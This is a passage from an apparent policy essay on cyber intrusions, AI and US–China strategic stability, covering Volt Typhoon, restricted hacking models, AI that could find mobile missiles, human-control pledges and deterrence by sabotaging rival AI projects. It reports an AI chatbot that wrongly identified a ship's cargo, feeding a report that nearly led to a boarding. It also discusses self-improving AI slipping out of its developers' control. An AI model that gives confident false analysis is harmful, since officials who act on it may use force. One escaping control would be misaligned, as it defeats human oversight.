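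American officials wanted the plan because it gave President Obama an option short of full-scale war. But Iranian officers would probably have read a sudden loss of power, communications and air defences as a sign that bombers were about to arrive. One participant called Nitro Zeus a "combined cyber and kinetic attack plan".

The United States shelved Nitro Zeus after Iran carried out its side of the 2015 nuclear deal. In *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*, Lin (2016), a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, asked what had become of the implants. He doubted that Washington had told Iran where they were, and thought it had probably left them in place rather than erased them. He saw the tactical sense in keeping them but was unsure whether doing so was wise.

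Even if the Americans had removed every implant, they could not easily have proved it. American aircrews watched Soviet ships carry the missiles away from Cuba in 1962, but Iran had no way to observe the deletion of programs it had never found. If Washington had handed over a list of implants, Iranian engineers would have wondered what it left out, much as UN inspectors had wondered about Iraq's declarations.

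### Volt Typhoon

Investigations by government agencies and private companies exposed the Chinese hacking campaign known as Volt Typhoon. American agencies and their allies first described it in May 2023. On 7 February 2024, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published a much more serious account, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, with the NSA, the FBI and other American and allied agencies. It reported that the hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, a US island in the western Pacific, and had kept their access to some networks for at least five years.

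The hackers usually got in through a flaw in a router or firewall, then stole an administrator's password. After that they mostly used tools already on the network, so their activity looked like ordinary maintenance. They also deleted some of the records that would have exposed them. In one case they reached a system that controlled physical equipment and were in a position to enter a second. The agencies warned that such access could let them disrupt energy and water supplies.

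The agencies had "high confidence" that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure, and thought they would do so in a major crisis or war with the United States. The agencies based this judgement on the hackers' targets and behaviour. Some of the victims were small organisations. Once inside, the hackers explored the network and then did very little, except return to steal fresh passwords to keep their access. In one network, they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. Spies would normally have taken much more information.

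This argument is convincing, and it shows that the cybersecurity dilemma is less severe for targets such as water companies, which have few secrets worth five years of effort. But a state can prepare for a war without planning to start one, as the Americans knew from their own implants in Iran. *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, interprets the campaign as a way to delay American forces by disrupting the civilian services they depend on. That would suit a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but also a government that expected the United States to intervene and wanted to discourage it.

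The attribution of Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state is strong but hard for outsiders to check, because it rests largely on investigations that American agencies carried out inside the affected organisations. Chinese officials rejected it, blaming a criminal group or accusing the United States of having an overactive imagination.

The US government had meanwhile disrupted a network of hijacked home and office routers that the hackers used to hide their traffic. The agencies told infrastructure companies how to search for intruders, and in March 2024 they sent company leaders a further warning. China must have lost some of its access through these measures, but they could not show how much remained, because the hackers' methods were designed to leave few traces.

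### The meeting in Geneva

In December 2024 about a dozen American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for half a day. The Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) describes the meeting, relying mostly on unnamed American officials. The Americans said that China did not seem to understand how dangerous it was to plant access in civilian infrastructure, or how far the United States would regard it as an act of war. They also doubted that President Xi and other leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing.

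Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan, but he did not say that China was responsible. A former US official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as an admission and a warning to stay out of a war over Taiwan. In public, China's embassy in Washington continued to accuse the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander China".

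The American interpretation is plausible. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, thought an official would make such a remark only if top leaders had told them to. But the interpretation relies on one side's account of an ambiguous conversation, and Wang could have been explaining why relations were bad without confirming anything.

If Wang's hint at China's role was a deliberate signal, it gave away little, because the Americans had already exposed the campaign and begun removing the hackers. The hint could also make the Americans worry about access they had not found. Because Wang admitted nothing directly, Beijing could warn Washington in private and still deny the intrusions in public.

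The meeting also showed that governments distinguish between kinds of hacking. Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies and spied on the calls and messages of senior officials and presidential campaigns. The Americans raised this in Geneva but spent most of their time on Volt Typhoon. They thought the telephone hacking was closer to the United States' own spying.

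### Pressure to use access early

A crisis can quickly destroy network access that took years to build. Governments expect spying and attacks during a crisis, so they search their networks more thoroughly and may disconnect anything suspicious. A rival that had planned to open a war by disabling their communications then has a reason to act before it loses that access.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure might be. A government would lose 60 in a war that began with its successful cyber attack, 100 in a war without that attack, and nothing if peace held. Attacking now makes war certain. The table shows how likely the government must think war is if it doesn't attack for attacking now to have the smaller expected loss.

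| Chance that the access survives if the government waits | Attack certain to work | Even chance that the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never worth attacking first | Never worth attacking first |
| 50% | 75% | 89% |
| 0% | 60% | 80% |

For instance, if the attack is certain to work and the access has an even chance of surviving, the average loss from a later war would be 80. The loss from attacking now is 60, so the threshold is 60/80, or 75%. Perishable access therefore gives leaders a reason to attack only if they already think war is likely, and that reason is weaker if they doubt that the attack will work.

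The government that finds an intruder faces a different pressure, to use its forces while its orders can still get through. Canopy Wing put the same pressure on Soviet leaders. Buchanan and Cunningham think this could happen between the United States and China, especially if leaders have little time and their cyber specialists are not part of the discussion. But they also think leaders might hold back, either because they don't take the threat seriously or because they think a war would be worse.

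Most research so far suggests that states show restraint in cyber conflict. No state is known to have answered a cyber attack by going to war. Americans in one survey were less willing to retaliate against a cyber attack than against a physical attack that did the same damage. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider studied, American officials and officers would not use cyber attacks early in a crisis, because the attacks seemed too provocative, or later on, because they seemed less effective than ordinary weapons. Lonergan and Lonergan's book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* argues that secrecy, technical difficulty and limited effects make cyber operations poor tools for rapid escalation.

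Jon Lindsay, another contributor to the roundtable, adds that hackers have a good reason to wait, because an attack, even a failed one, can reveal their methods and end the spying that depended on them. He also thinks a government that discovers deep intrusions might make concessions, because it has learned it would do badly in a war.

These findings come mostly from peacetime, surveys and games. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both acquired serious cyber forces in the mid-2000s. Until recently, China was also much weaker than the United States in conventional weapons, which gave it good reason to avoid escalation whatever it found on its networks. The Lonergans themselves think escalation becomes more plausible when a cyber operation seems to threaten a state's ability to fight. Volt Typhoon's access to infrastructure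 that American bases depend on nearly fits that description.

Chinese scholars also disagree about the danger. Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, found that states do not inevitably assume the worst after a cyber attack. Lyu Jinghua, a former Chinese colonel, and Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment warned that cyberspace could be one of the first places where a conflict between China and the United States became dangerous, because cyber weapons are most useful early. Buchanan and Cunningham found no sign that the Chinese military had planned for the risk that its spying might be mistaken for preparation to attack. In 2020 the United States had a hotline with Russia for cyber incidents, but its only cyber hotline with China was for crime.

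Most intrusions will probably pass without a war, but the evidence that this would hold is much weaker for a crisis over Taiwan in which one side finds hackers in its military communications. Undetected intrusions can be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win.

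### Stopping missiles before launch

Missile defence normally begins after launch, but the Pentagon has also looked for ways to stop missiles "left of launch", meaning earlier on a left-to-right timeline. According to Breaking Defense, an American news site, hackers could enter an enemy's command network and block the order to fire, or electronic jamming could send missiles off course. Bob Work, then the deputy defence secretary, said he didn't "really want a kinetic solution" and thought such methods held more promise than interceptors.

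Work's enthusiasm does not show that the methods worked. Retired commanders told the site that secrecy kept the people who might need these weapons from learning about them. One of the commanders, Kenneth Todorov, a former deputy director of the Missile Defense Agency, thought the newest methods were still some way off. American commanders therefore could not count on these methods, although an enemy who read Work's remarks would have taken a risk by ignoring them.

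A nuclear state can search its launch systems for intruders, but it cannot prove there are none. A flaw might lie in a component it bought years earlier, or in a part of the network its engineers rarely examine. Xi made this point about China's networks in 2016, when he warned that a weakness could stay hidden for years and complained that "we do not know who came in".

More missiles would not solve the problem. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that an enemy can block its launch orders. If all its missiles depend on the same network, the chance that none will fire is 20% whether it has 20 missiles or 200. A second network with the same risk would reduce the chance to 4%, but only if no single flaw could disable both.

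The other remedies are more dangerous. A government could let local commanders fire without orders, which would make an unauthorised launch more likely. It could automate part of the launch decision, or plan to fire early in a crisis while its orders could still get through. Each would protect its ability to retaliate but also increase the risk that a false alarm led to nuclear war.

Chinese scholars have supported proposals that China and the United States promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems. Neither side could verify the other's compliance, because satellites cannot detect hacking. The promise would still have some value, because neither side could pass off an intrusion discovered in those systems as ordinary spying. But the United States would have to give up a possible defence against Chinese missiles in return for a Chinese promise it could not check.

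### Restricted hacking models

By 2026 the best AI models could find flaws in software quickly and in large numbers. This could make access to a rival's networks easier to gain and easier to lose. If a target has a 5% chance each month of closing a particular way into its network, that way in has a 54% chance of lasting a year. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the chance of lasting a year falls to 7%. Hackers who relied on that access would be under more pressure to use it early. But if their own AI could find a new way in within days, losing the old one would matter much less. The effect on crisis stability depends on whether attackers can find new flaws faster than defenders repair them.

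The AI company Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026) reported that dozens of security experts asked the government to lift the order because it had taken the best tools away from people who find and repair flaws.

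One reported reason for the order was that a group linked to China might have gained access to Mythos. The Taiwanese site TechNews relayed this from the American outlet Semafor in *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* ("There is a reason for the export controls on Anthropic: foreign media report concern over Chinese access", 2026). If the report is right, the controls were meant to stop a leak. They also showed Beijing that Washington thought the model was valuable enough to protect.

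*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing promotes open AI in public but privately feared Mythos, a closed American model. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote about Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a journal of the country's internet regulator. He called them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and a risk to China's critical infrastructure, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

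Chen had an interest in emphasising the threat, since his ministry would benefit from a larger budget for cyber operations. American officials believe that Salt Typhoon's hackers work for the ministry. Hacking was only one of six dangers he listed, and the first was that AI could threaten the Communist Party's political control. But his concern about the models was reasonable, because Chinese engineers knew that Mythos existed and had some idea of what it could do, but could not freely test it on their own systems or see how the US government was using it.

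A company may keep such a model closed so that criminals and hostile states cannot use it. A Chinese planner can still reasonably suspect that American agencies will use it to break into Chinese networks while Chinese defenders have nothing as good. The planner faces the cybersecurity dilemma again, because the same model can find flaws to repair or to exploit.

Giving China access to the model would help its engineers protect hospitals and power stations, but the Ministry of State Security could use the same access to attack American ones. It would be safer to report the flaws the model finds to the developers of widely used software, whose repairs would protect Chinese users as well. This would prove only that the Americans had disclosed some flaws, since they could still be keeping others for themselves.

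To prepare for the threat, China's security companies and leading universities were by late June building up AI agents and training specialists for both defence and attack, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. In July Beijing also warned of security risks in older versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic replied that it had never authorised people in China to use the tool, Chow (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*.

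Chinese officials also met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to China's best models, as Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*. American researchers can download many Chinese models and measure how well they hack. If Beijing kept a model closed, American planners would have to guess at its abilities, as Chinese planners do with Mythos.

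## Military AI and China's fear for its nuclear missiles

Chinese planners also have to guess whether American AI could find their nuclear missiles. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and promises never to use them first, so its deterrent depends on having enough missiles left to retaliate after an American attack. It carries many of its long-range missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide. Satellites can photograph the trucks, but someone has to find them in the photographs before they drive away, and AI could do this much faster than people.

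On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised it. The Chinese researchers warned that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two of them, from the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that the United States could cut its decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes "to 90 seconds or less".

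### What researchers write and what the government believes

The studies show that the subject worries Chinese military researchers, but their articles are not official threat assessments. When an earlier New York Times article on Chinese nuclear strategy quoted an author named Chen Jiaqi, the Union of Concerned Scientists looked into Chen's background in *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*. Chen had been working with graduate students at a former logistics institute, and a search of China's main publications database found only one article by Chen on military affairs, the one the newspaper had quoted.

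The Academy of Military Science is a much better guide because it is the Chinese military's leading research institution, but its researchers may disagree, and one who describes a serious American threat also makes a case for funding research into it. The number of studies is also weak evidence, because AI is a fashionable subject. Chinese technical journals follow American work on military AI closely, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2026). Some of the articles may therefore repeat American predictions rather than add evidence about what American forces can do.

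Chinese officials speak in more general terms. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and raise the risk of miscalculation. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported both remarks, and neither remark mentions Chinese missiles.

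Little can be inferred from this silence, because a government that called its own missiles easy to find would weaken its deterrent. The government probably does share the general fear. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the New York Times that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing, and Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said Beijing believes AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive. The figure of 90 seconds is two authors' forecast and has no similar support.

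### From a photograph to a target

To destroy a mobile missile, an attacker has to complete several steps, and AI could help with each. Satellites, aircraft and radio receivers first collect data, and software can direct them to where a launcher is most likely to be. Other software then searches the images for possible launchers. Data fusion then combines clues that mean little separately, such as a large vehicle on radar, a radio message from the same valley and an open gate at a nearby missile base. Finally, the attacker has to track the launcher between sightings, assign a weapon to it and keep updating the weapon's aim.

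| Step | What AI could add | What a rival can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pointing sensors at the likeliest places | Satellite orbits and patrol flights |
| Recognition | Searching thousands of images for launchers | Published research and some contracts, but not the error rate |
| Data fusion | Combining images, radar and intercepted signals | Almost nothing |
| Tracking | Predicting where a launcher will go between sightings | Almost nothing |
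| Targeting | Choosing a weapon and updating its aim | The weapons and some exercises, but not the speed |

Decision speed matters because the launcher moves. Suppose it drives at 40 km an hour and an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If commanders spend 30 minutes deciding after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 40 km of that sighting when the missile lands, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If they decide in 90 seconds, the radius falls to 21 km and the area to about 1,400 square kilometres, still far more than one warhead could cover. Because faster decisions cannot shorten the missile's flight, the attacker would also have to keep the launcher in view and redirect the missile on its way, or use weapons based much closer to China.

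The 90-second claim is therefore less alarming than it seems. A president planning a surprise attack could take weeks to decide on it, and would need speed only for the final choice of moving targets. Quick decisions matter more to a country that is under attack and wants to launch its missiles before it loses them. A Chinese planner could still reasonably worry, because a system built to help a country launch under attack would also help with a surprise attack.

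### Why the satellite does not reveal the software

Outside physicists could judge a proposed space interceptor from its weight, but they have no similar calculation for software. Sisson explains in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that militaries place AI models inside existing sensors, data systems and command systems. A satellite looks the same from the ground whether its images go to an error-prone analyst or a highly accurate model. Engineers can also replace the model overnight, so even a spy who learned its error rate might soon have an outdated figure.

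Public documents reveal more about what the United States wants from military AI than about how well it performs. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for an "AI-first" force, in which AI would support everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning finding and attacking a target. But Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. This should reassure China only a little, because software that finds conventional missile launchers in Iran would be a good starting point for finding nuclear ones in China.

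A war is the closest thing to a public test of these systems. Chinese officers can study which Iranian targets the United States hit and how quickly, but they cannot easily tell how much of the success came from AI rather than spies, control of the air or Iranian mistakes. Iran is also much smaller than China and has weaker air defences, so American drones could watch its roads in a way they could not watch China's.

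American analysts have the same difficulty with Chinese systems. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Landship Information Technology, a Chinese company, said its software could rapidly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The company made its claim in a paper promoting its services, and the university's figure measures the system's speed, not whether its scenarios resemble a real war. Yuan (2026) describes Chinese interest in AI for nuclear command, decision-making and even autonomous nuclear weapons. An American planner who assumes the worst could make a frightening forecast from such material, as Chinese planners can from Hegseth's strategy.

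### Decoys, oceans and bad odds

Lorries far outnumber launchers, which makes the search harder than a high detection rate suggests. If there were 100 launchers among 100,000 other heavy vehicles, software that recognised 95% of the launchers but mistook 1% of the other vehicles for them would report 95 real launchers and 1,000 false ones. Only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. If better software cut that error rate to 0.1%, the share of correct alerts would rise to 49%. China could then reduce it to 20% by deploying 300 decoys that look as convincing as real launchers.

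Good decoys have to fool several kinds of sensor, because data fusion can expose one that looks right but gives off no heat or radio signals. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, notes that Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that imitate the appearance, radar reflection and heat of real equipment. It adds that AI could also help the side hiding its weapons, by planting false images in satellite feeds or steering underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

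AI faces physical limits because even very good software cannot find a launcher in camera images if the launcher is inside a tunnel. The article lists tiny changes in sea temperature and the swirling wake behind a submarine among the signals that very advanced AI might use, but sensors must first be able to distinguish these signals from the sea's own movements. Sanchez's finding that AI will improve submarine detection only gradually applies here too. China's submarines are more exposed than this suggests if they have to pass through narrow waters where an enemy can wait. Chinese analysts have themselves proposed using groups of underwater drones to track American submarines at such chokepoints.

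An attacker also has to find nearly all the missiles. If an American strike had a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 Chinese launchers, about ten would survive. At 99%, about one would survive, and if each launcher's fate were independent, there would be a 37% chance that none did. A president who ordered a strike without knowing which figure was right would be taking an enormous risk. The real uncertainty is greater because the launchers' fates are not independent. Most of them could be saved by one successful Chinese trick or exposed by one Chinese mistake.

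This is the best argument that uncertainty about AI discourages a first strike. The Modern War Institute article makes it, but also predicts that uncertainty will encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying. That is because, with the same numbers, a cautious American would assume the strike is 90% effective, while a cautious Chinese planner would assume 99%. To be sure that ten launchers survive, China would then need about 1,000 instead of 100, and even more if Golden Dome could stop their missiles. Uncertainty about AI can therefore improve crisis stability while damaging arms race stability.

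The benefit in a crisis depends on how China responds. China's leaders might fear the 99% system so much that they prepare to fire their missiles before they lose them. That would lower the threshold at which an American president would see any advantage in acting first.

A war that begins as a conventional one carries a further danger. Jiang (2026), a Chinese scholar at Fudan University, discusses how AI adds to entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same satellites and networks. American software searching for conventional launchers might also find and track nuclear ones. Chinese officers who noticed the search could not tell which kind of launcher the software was meant to find.

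### What China has built

China's visible nuclear forces have grown a great deal. CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads tripled between 2020 and 2024, and that the Pentagon expects 1,000 by 2030 and further growth until at least 2035. The Federation of American Scientists now estimates that China has about 620 warheads. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. At a parade in September 2025 it displayed land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time, and in July 2026 it tested a missile from a submarine.

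The timing suggests that AI explains little of China's nuclear buildup so far. Work on the silos began in early 2020, and most of the growth in warheads came before the capabilities of recent AI models were clear. Chinese engineers were already writing about military AI by 2018, so some planners may have foreseen the danger, but they had older reasons to worry. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described experts as divided over whether China was responding to threats such as American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, or pursuing larger political aims. AI fits the first explanation more easily, because it would make accurate weapons more useful against moving targets.

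The new silos are ambiguous evidence of China's fear that its missiles will be found. Their locations are known, so they are a strange choice if that is China's main fear. They make more sense if China no longer expects to hide its missiles reliably. The Arms Control Association reported that American intelligence believes about a third of the new silos hold missiles. An attacker who didn't know which third would have to hit all 320 silos to destroy roughly 107 missiles. This may not be deliberate, since China may not have finished loading the silos.

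Submarines are a more direct response to satellites that can find missile trucks, and the July test is consistent with that purpose. But submarines and their missiles take many years to develop, and China would want them even if AI did not worry it. New tunnels, large numbers of decoys or a change in how often launchers move would be better evidence of a response to AI, but China has good reason to hide all three.

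In a November 2025 policy paper, China repeated that it would not use nuclear weapons first and would keep its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security". That minimum could be almost any number of missiles. If Chinese planners believe that AI would let the United States destroy more of their force, they will also believe that the minimum has risen.

### Launching on warning

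China can also reduce the damage of a first strike by launching its missiles after it detects an attack but before the enemy warheads arrive, which Chinese writers call an early-warning counterstrike. This is a natural response to a fear that missiles can no longer hide, because missiles already in flight do not have to survive the strike. However, an error in the warning system could start a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that a policy of launching on warning may leave leaders only minutes to decide.

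The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* finds that Chinese military writing emphasizes speed more than the risk of false alarms. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* calls for a rapid response and for keeping land-based missiles on high alert, and barely mentions mistaken warnings. A 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about false negatives, such as a warning system missing a real attack. American military analysts did not share this emphasis.

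A country with a small nuclear force has good reason to fear a missed attack more than a false alarm, because it could lose the whole force in one attack. But this fear becomes dangerous if it leads China to make its warning software more sensitive. The software would then catch more real attacks but also produce more false alarms, unless the sensors or the model also improved.

China began moving towards launching on warning before the current alarm about AI, so AI cannot be the original cause. But AI could easily become the main argument for going further. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States could decide to strike within 90 seconds, they will want a warning system and a chain of command almost as fast.

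### The false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also distort a government's view of its rival without any deception by the rival. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report prepared using AI circulated through the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

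An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the underlying evidence and stopped the operation.

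CNN relied on four unnamed people and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One of them said the report "almost started a war", which is probably too strong, because China could have responded to a boarding in many ways short of fighting. The basic account is still credible and worrying. The United States nearly used force against a Chinese ship during another war, and Beijing would have had trouble believing that a chatbot was to blame.

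Intelligence failures of this kind are older than AI. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories also came from a single bad source, an informant code-named Curveball, and gained authority as it moved through official reports. But Curveball was one man, and investigators could eventually question him. Thousands of analysts can now use AI to produce polished reports in minutes, and CNN found that the American military had no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

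People were involved at every stage of the ship episode, from asking the question to sending out the report and planning the boarding. They mistakenly trusted the machine's answer, an error psychologists call automation bias. Other people then corrected the mistake because they had time to look at the evidence. Leaders with 90 seconds to respond to a nuclear warning would not have that time.

### Promises of human control

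The United States was the first of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises to make a formal promise about AI and nuclear weapons. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, it said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" at every essential step in advising the president on whether to use nuclear weapons and in carrying out the decision. Britain and France adopted similar language that year. American officials then spent about two years seeking a matching statement from China.

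Starting in 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and security for unofficial talks. The experts found that they often meant different things by the same words, so they wrote a joint glossary. They also agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions. Brookings (2025) connects this work to the statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, which affirmed the same principle.

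The Lima statement covers less than the American promise of 2022. It requires human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but does not mention the information on which leaders would base that decision. A leader could make the final choice after AI had selected the evidence, written the summary and listed the options. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singaporean research school RSIS, separates the statement from the wider question of how the two countries use AI in their nuclear command systems, which both remain secretive about.

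Neither country can check whether the other keeps the promise. The promise was also easy to make, since few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. Scharre and Depp still call it a valuable first step, which seems fair because the statement gave officials an agreed principle from which to negotiate something more specific.

In September 2026 two members of the unofficial dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang, proposed limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang proposed banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments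 could not use the phrase for very different amounts of automation.

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software reacted to something suspicious and the other country mistook this for an attack, the first could call to explain that it was an accident or that it was investigating. The idea is sensible, but a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. China also has a poor record with hotlines. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system would want to talk until the leadership had agreed on a response, which could take days.

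Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" in which AI plays a part (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). This is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but being "involved" in a decision is weaker than controlling it. For example, the American officers who nearly boarded the Chinese ship were involved in that decision. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

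The US and China also want to keep their freedom to use AI. Both declined to join an international declaration on the responsible military use of AI, even though China's delegate at the summit urged countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Experts at CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and want both sides to consider AI's benefits too.

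These promises would not remove the fear described in the Chinese studies. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats AI in nuclear command and AI that threatens second-strike forces as separate risks. With complete human control over the launch decision, a president could still order an attack on missiles that AI had found.

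The United States would struggle to reassure China by revealing how well its software finds mobile launchers. If it said the software worked badly, China would have no reason to believe it. If it proved the software worked well, Chinese engineers could use the proof to improve their decoys, and China would have even more reason to build missiles. Green and Long's theory therefore predicts that Washington will say nothing. The two governments could instead limit equipment they can see, as the ABM Treaty did with radars, but the United States also uses the satellites and drones that might find Chinese launchers for many other jobs it would not give up.

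Smaller steps look easier. Perry World House notes that much military AI comes from commercial companies whose standards and testing practices are partly public, so an agreement could refer to those standards and practices without exposing secret programmes. Shared reliability tests might prevent another false report like the one about the ship. American officials could also stop making sweeping claims about AI superweapons, as the Modern War Institute article recommends. Chinese researchers read those claims and have no way to tell which are exaggerated.

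## The race to superintelligence: can rivals watch each other's AI projects?

Chinese military researchers worry about what American AI could do to their missiles. A much larger fear is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If only one state had it, that state might quickly develop weapons and defences that no rival could match. A rival that expected this would want to stop the project before it succeeded, so it would need to know how far along the project was.

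*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this expectation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

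### Deterrence by sabotage

The argument starts with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of progress into a year. If the developer kept control of the resulting AI, its government might be able to dominate every other state, while losing control would put everyone in danger. Rival governments could accept neither outcome, so they would sabotage the project before it finished, and a government that expected this would have little reason to begin.

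Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a rival's AI project, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Sabotage could escalate in steps, beginning with spying on developers' phones and messages. A rival would then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. After that it could openly attack data centres and their power plants, first with software and then with missiles. The last step would be a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its data centres by putting them underground, because underground sites would take three to five times as long to build and rivals could still use hackers or insiders.

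A government can sensibly make this threat only if it can see what its rival is doing. It has to find the project, work out whether it involves automated research or an ordinary commercial model, and judge how close it is to success. It may start a war over a commercial product if it acts too soon, or find that the rival has already won if it waits too long.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to rely on spies at first, and then to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage. They compare these inspections with the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to check for hidden deployments. They also suggest that AI inspectors could one day read the code at a data centre and report only whether it broke the rules. Unlike a human, an AI inspector could forget what it had read, but the inspected state would have to trust that it did.

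### Buildings and ideas

The physical parts of AI development are much easier to observe than the rest.

| Part of AI development | What outsiders can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Location, size and construction schedule | Which models they train or run |
| Chips | Sales, export licences and approximate totals | Smuggled chips and who uses them |
| Power | Rough capacity, from cooling equipment and power lines | The share that goes to training |
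| Researchers | Hiring and publications | What they are working on now |
| Algorithms | Published methods and downloadable models | Unpublished improvements |
| Training results | Scores that developers choose to release | Failed runs and unreleased models |

*Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI, last updated on 6 November 2026, shows how much outsiders can learn about a single site. Horinger is a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, can supply its computers with 170 megawatts, and cost $6.4 billion. The group combined satellite images with company statements, information about the available chips and a model of the cooling equipment. Cooling equipment helps analysts estimate power use because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and satellites can see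 the equipment because it stands outdoors.

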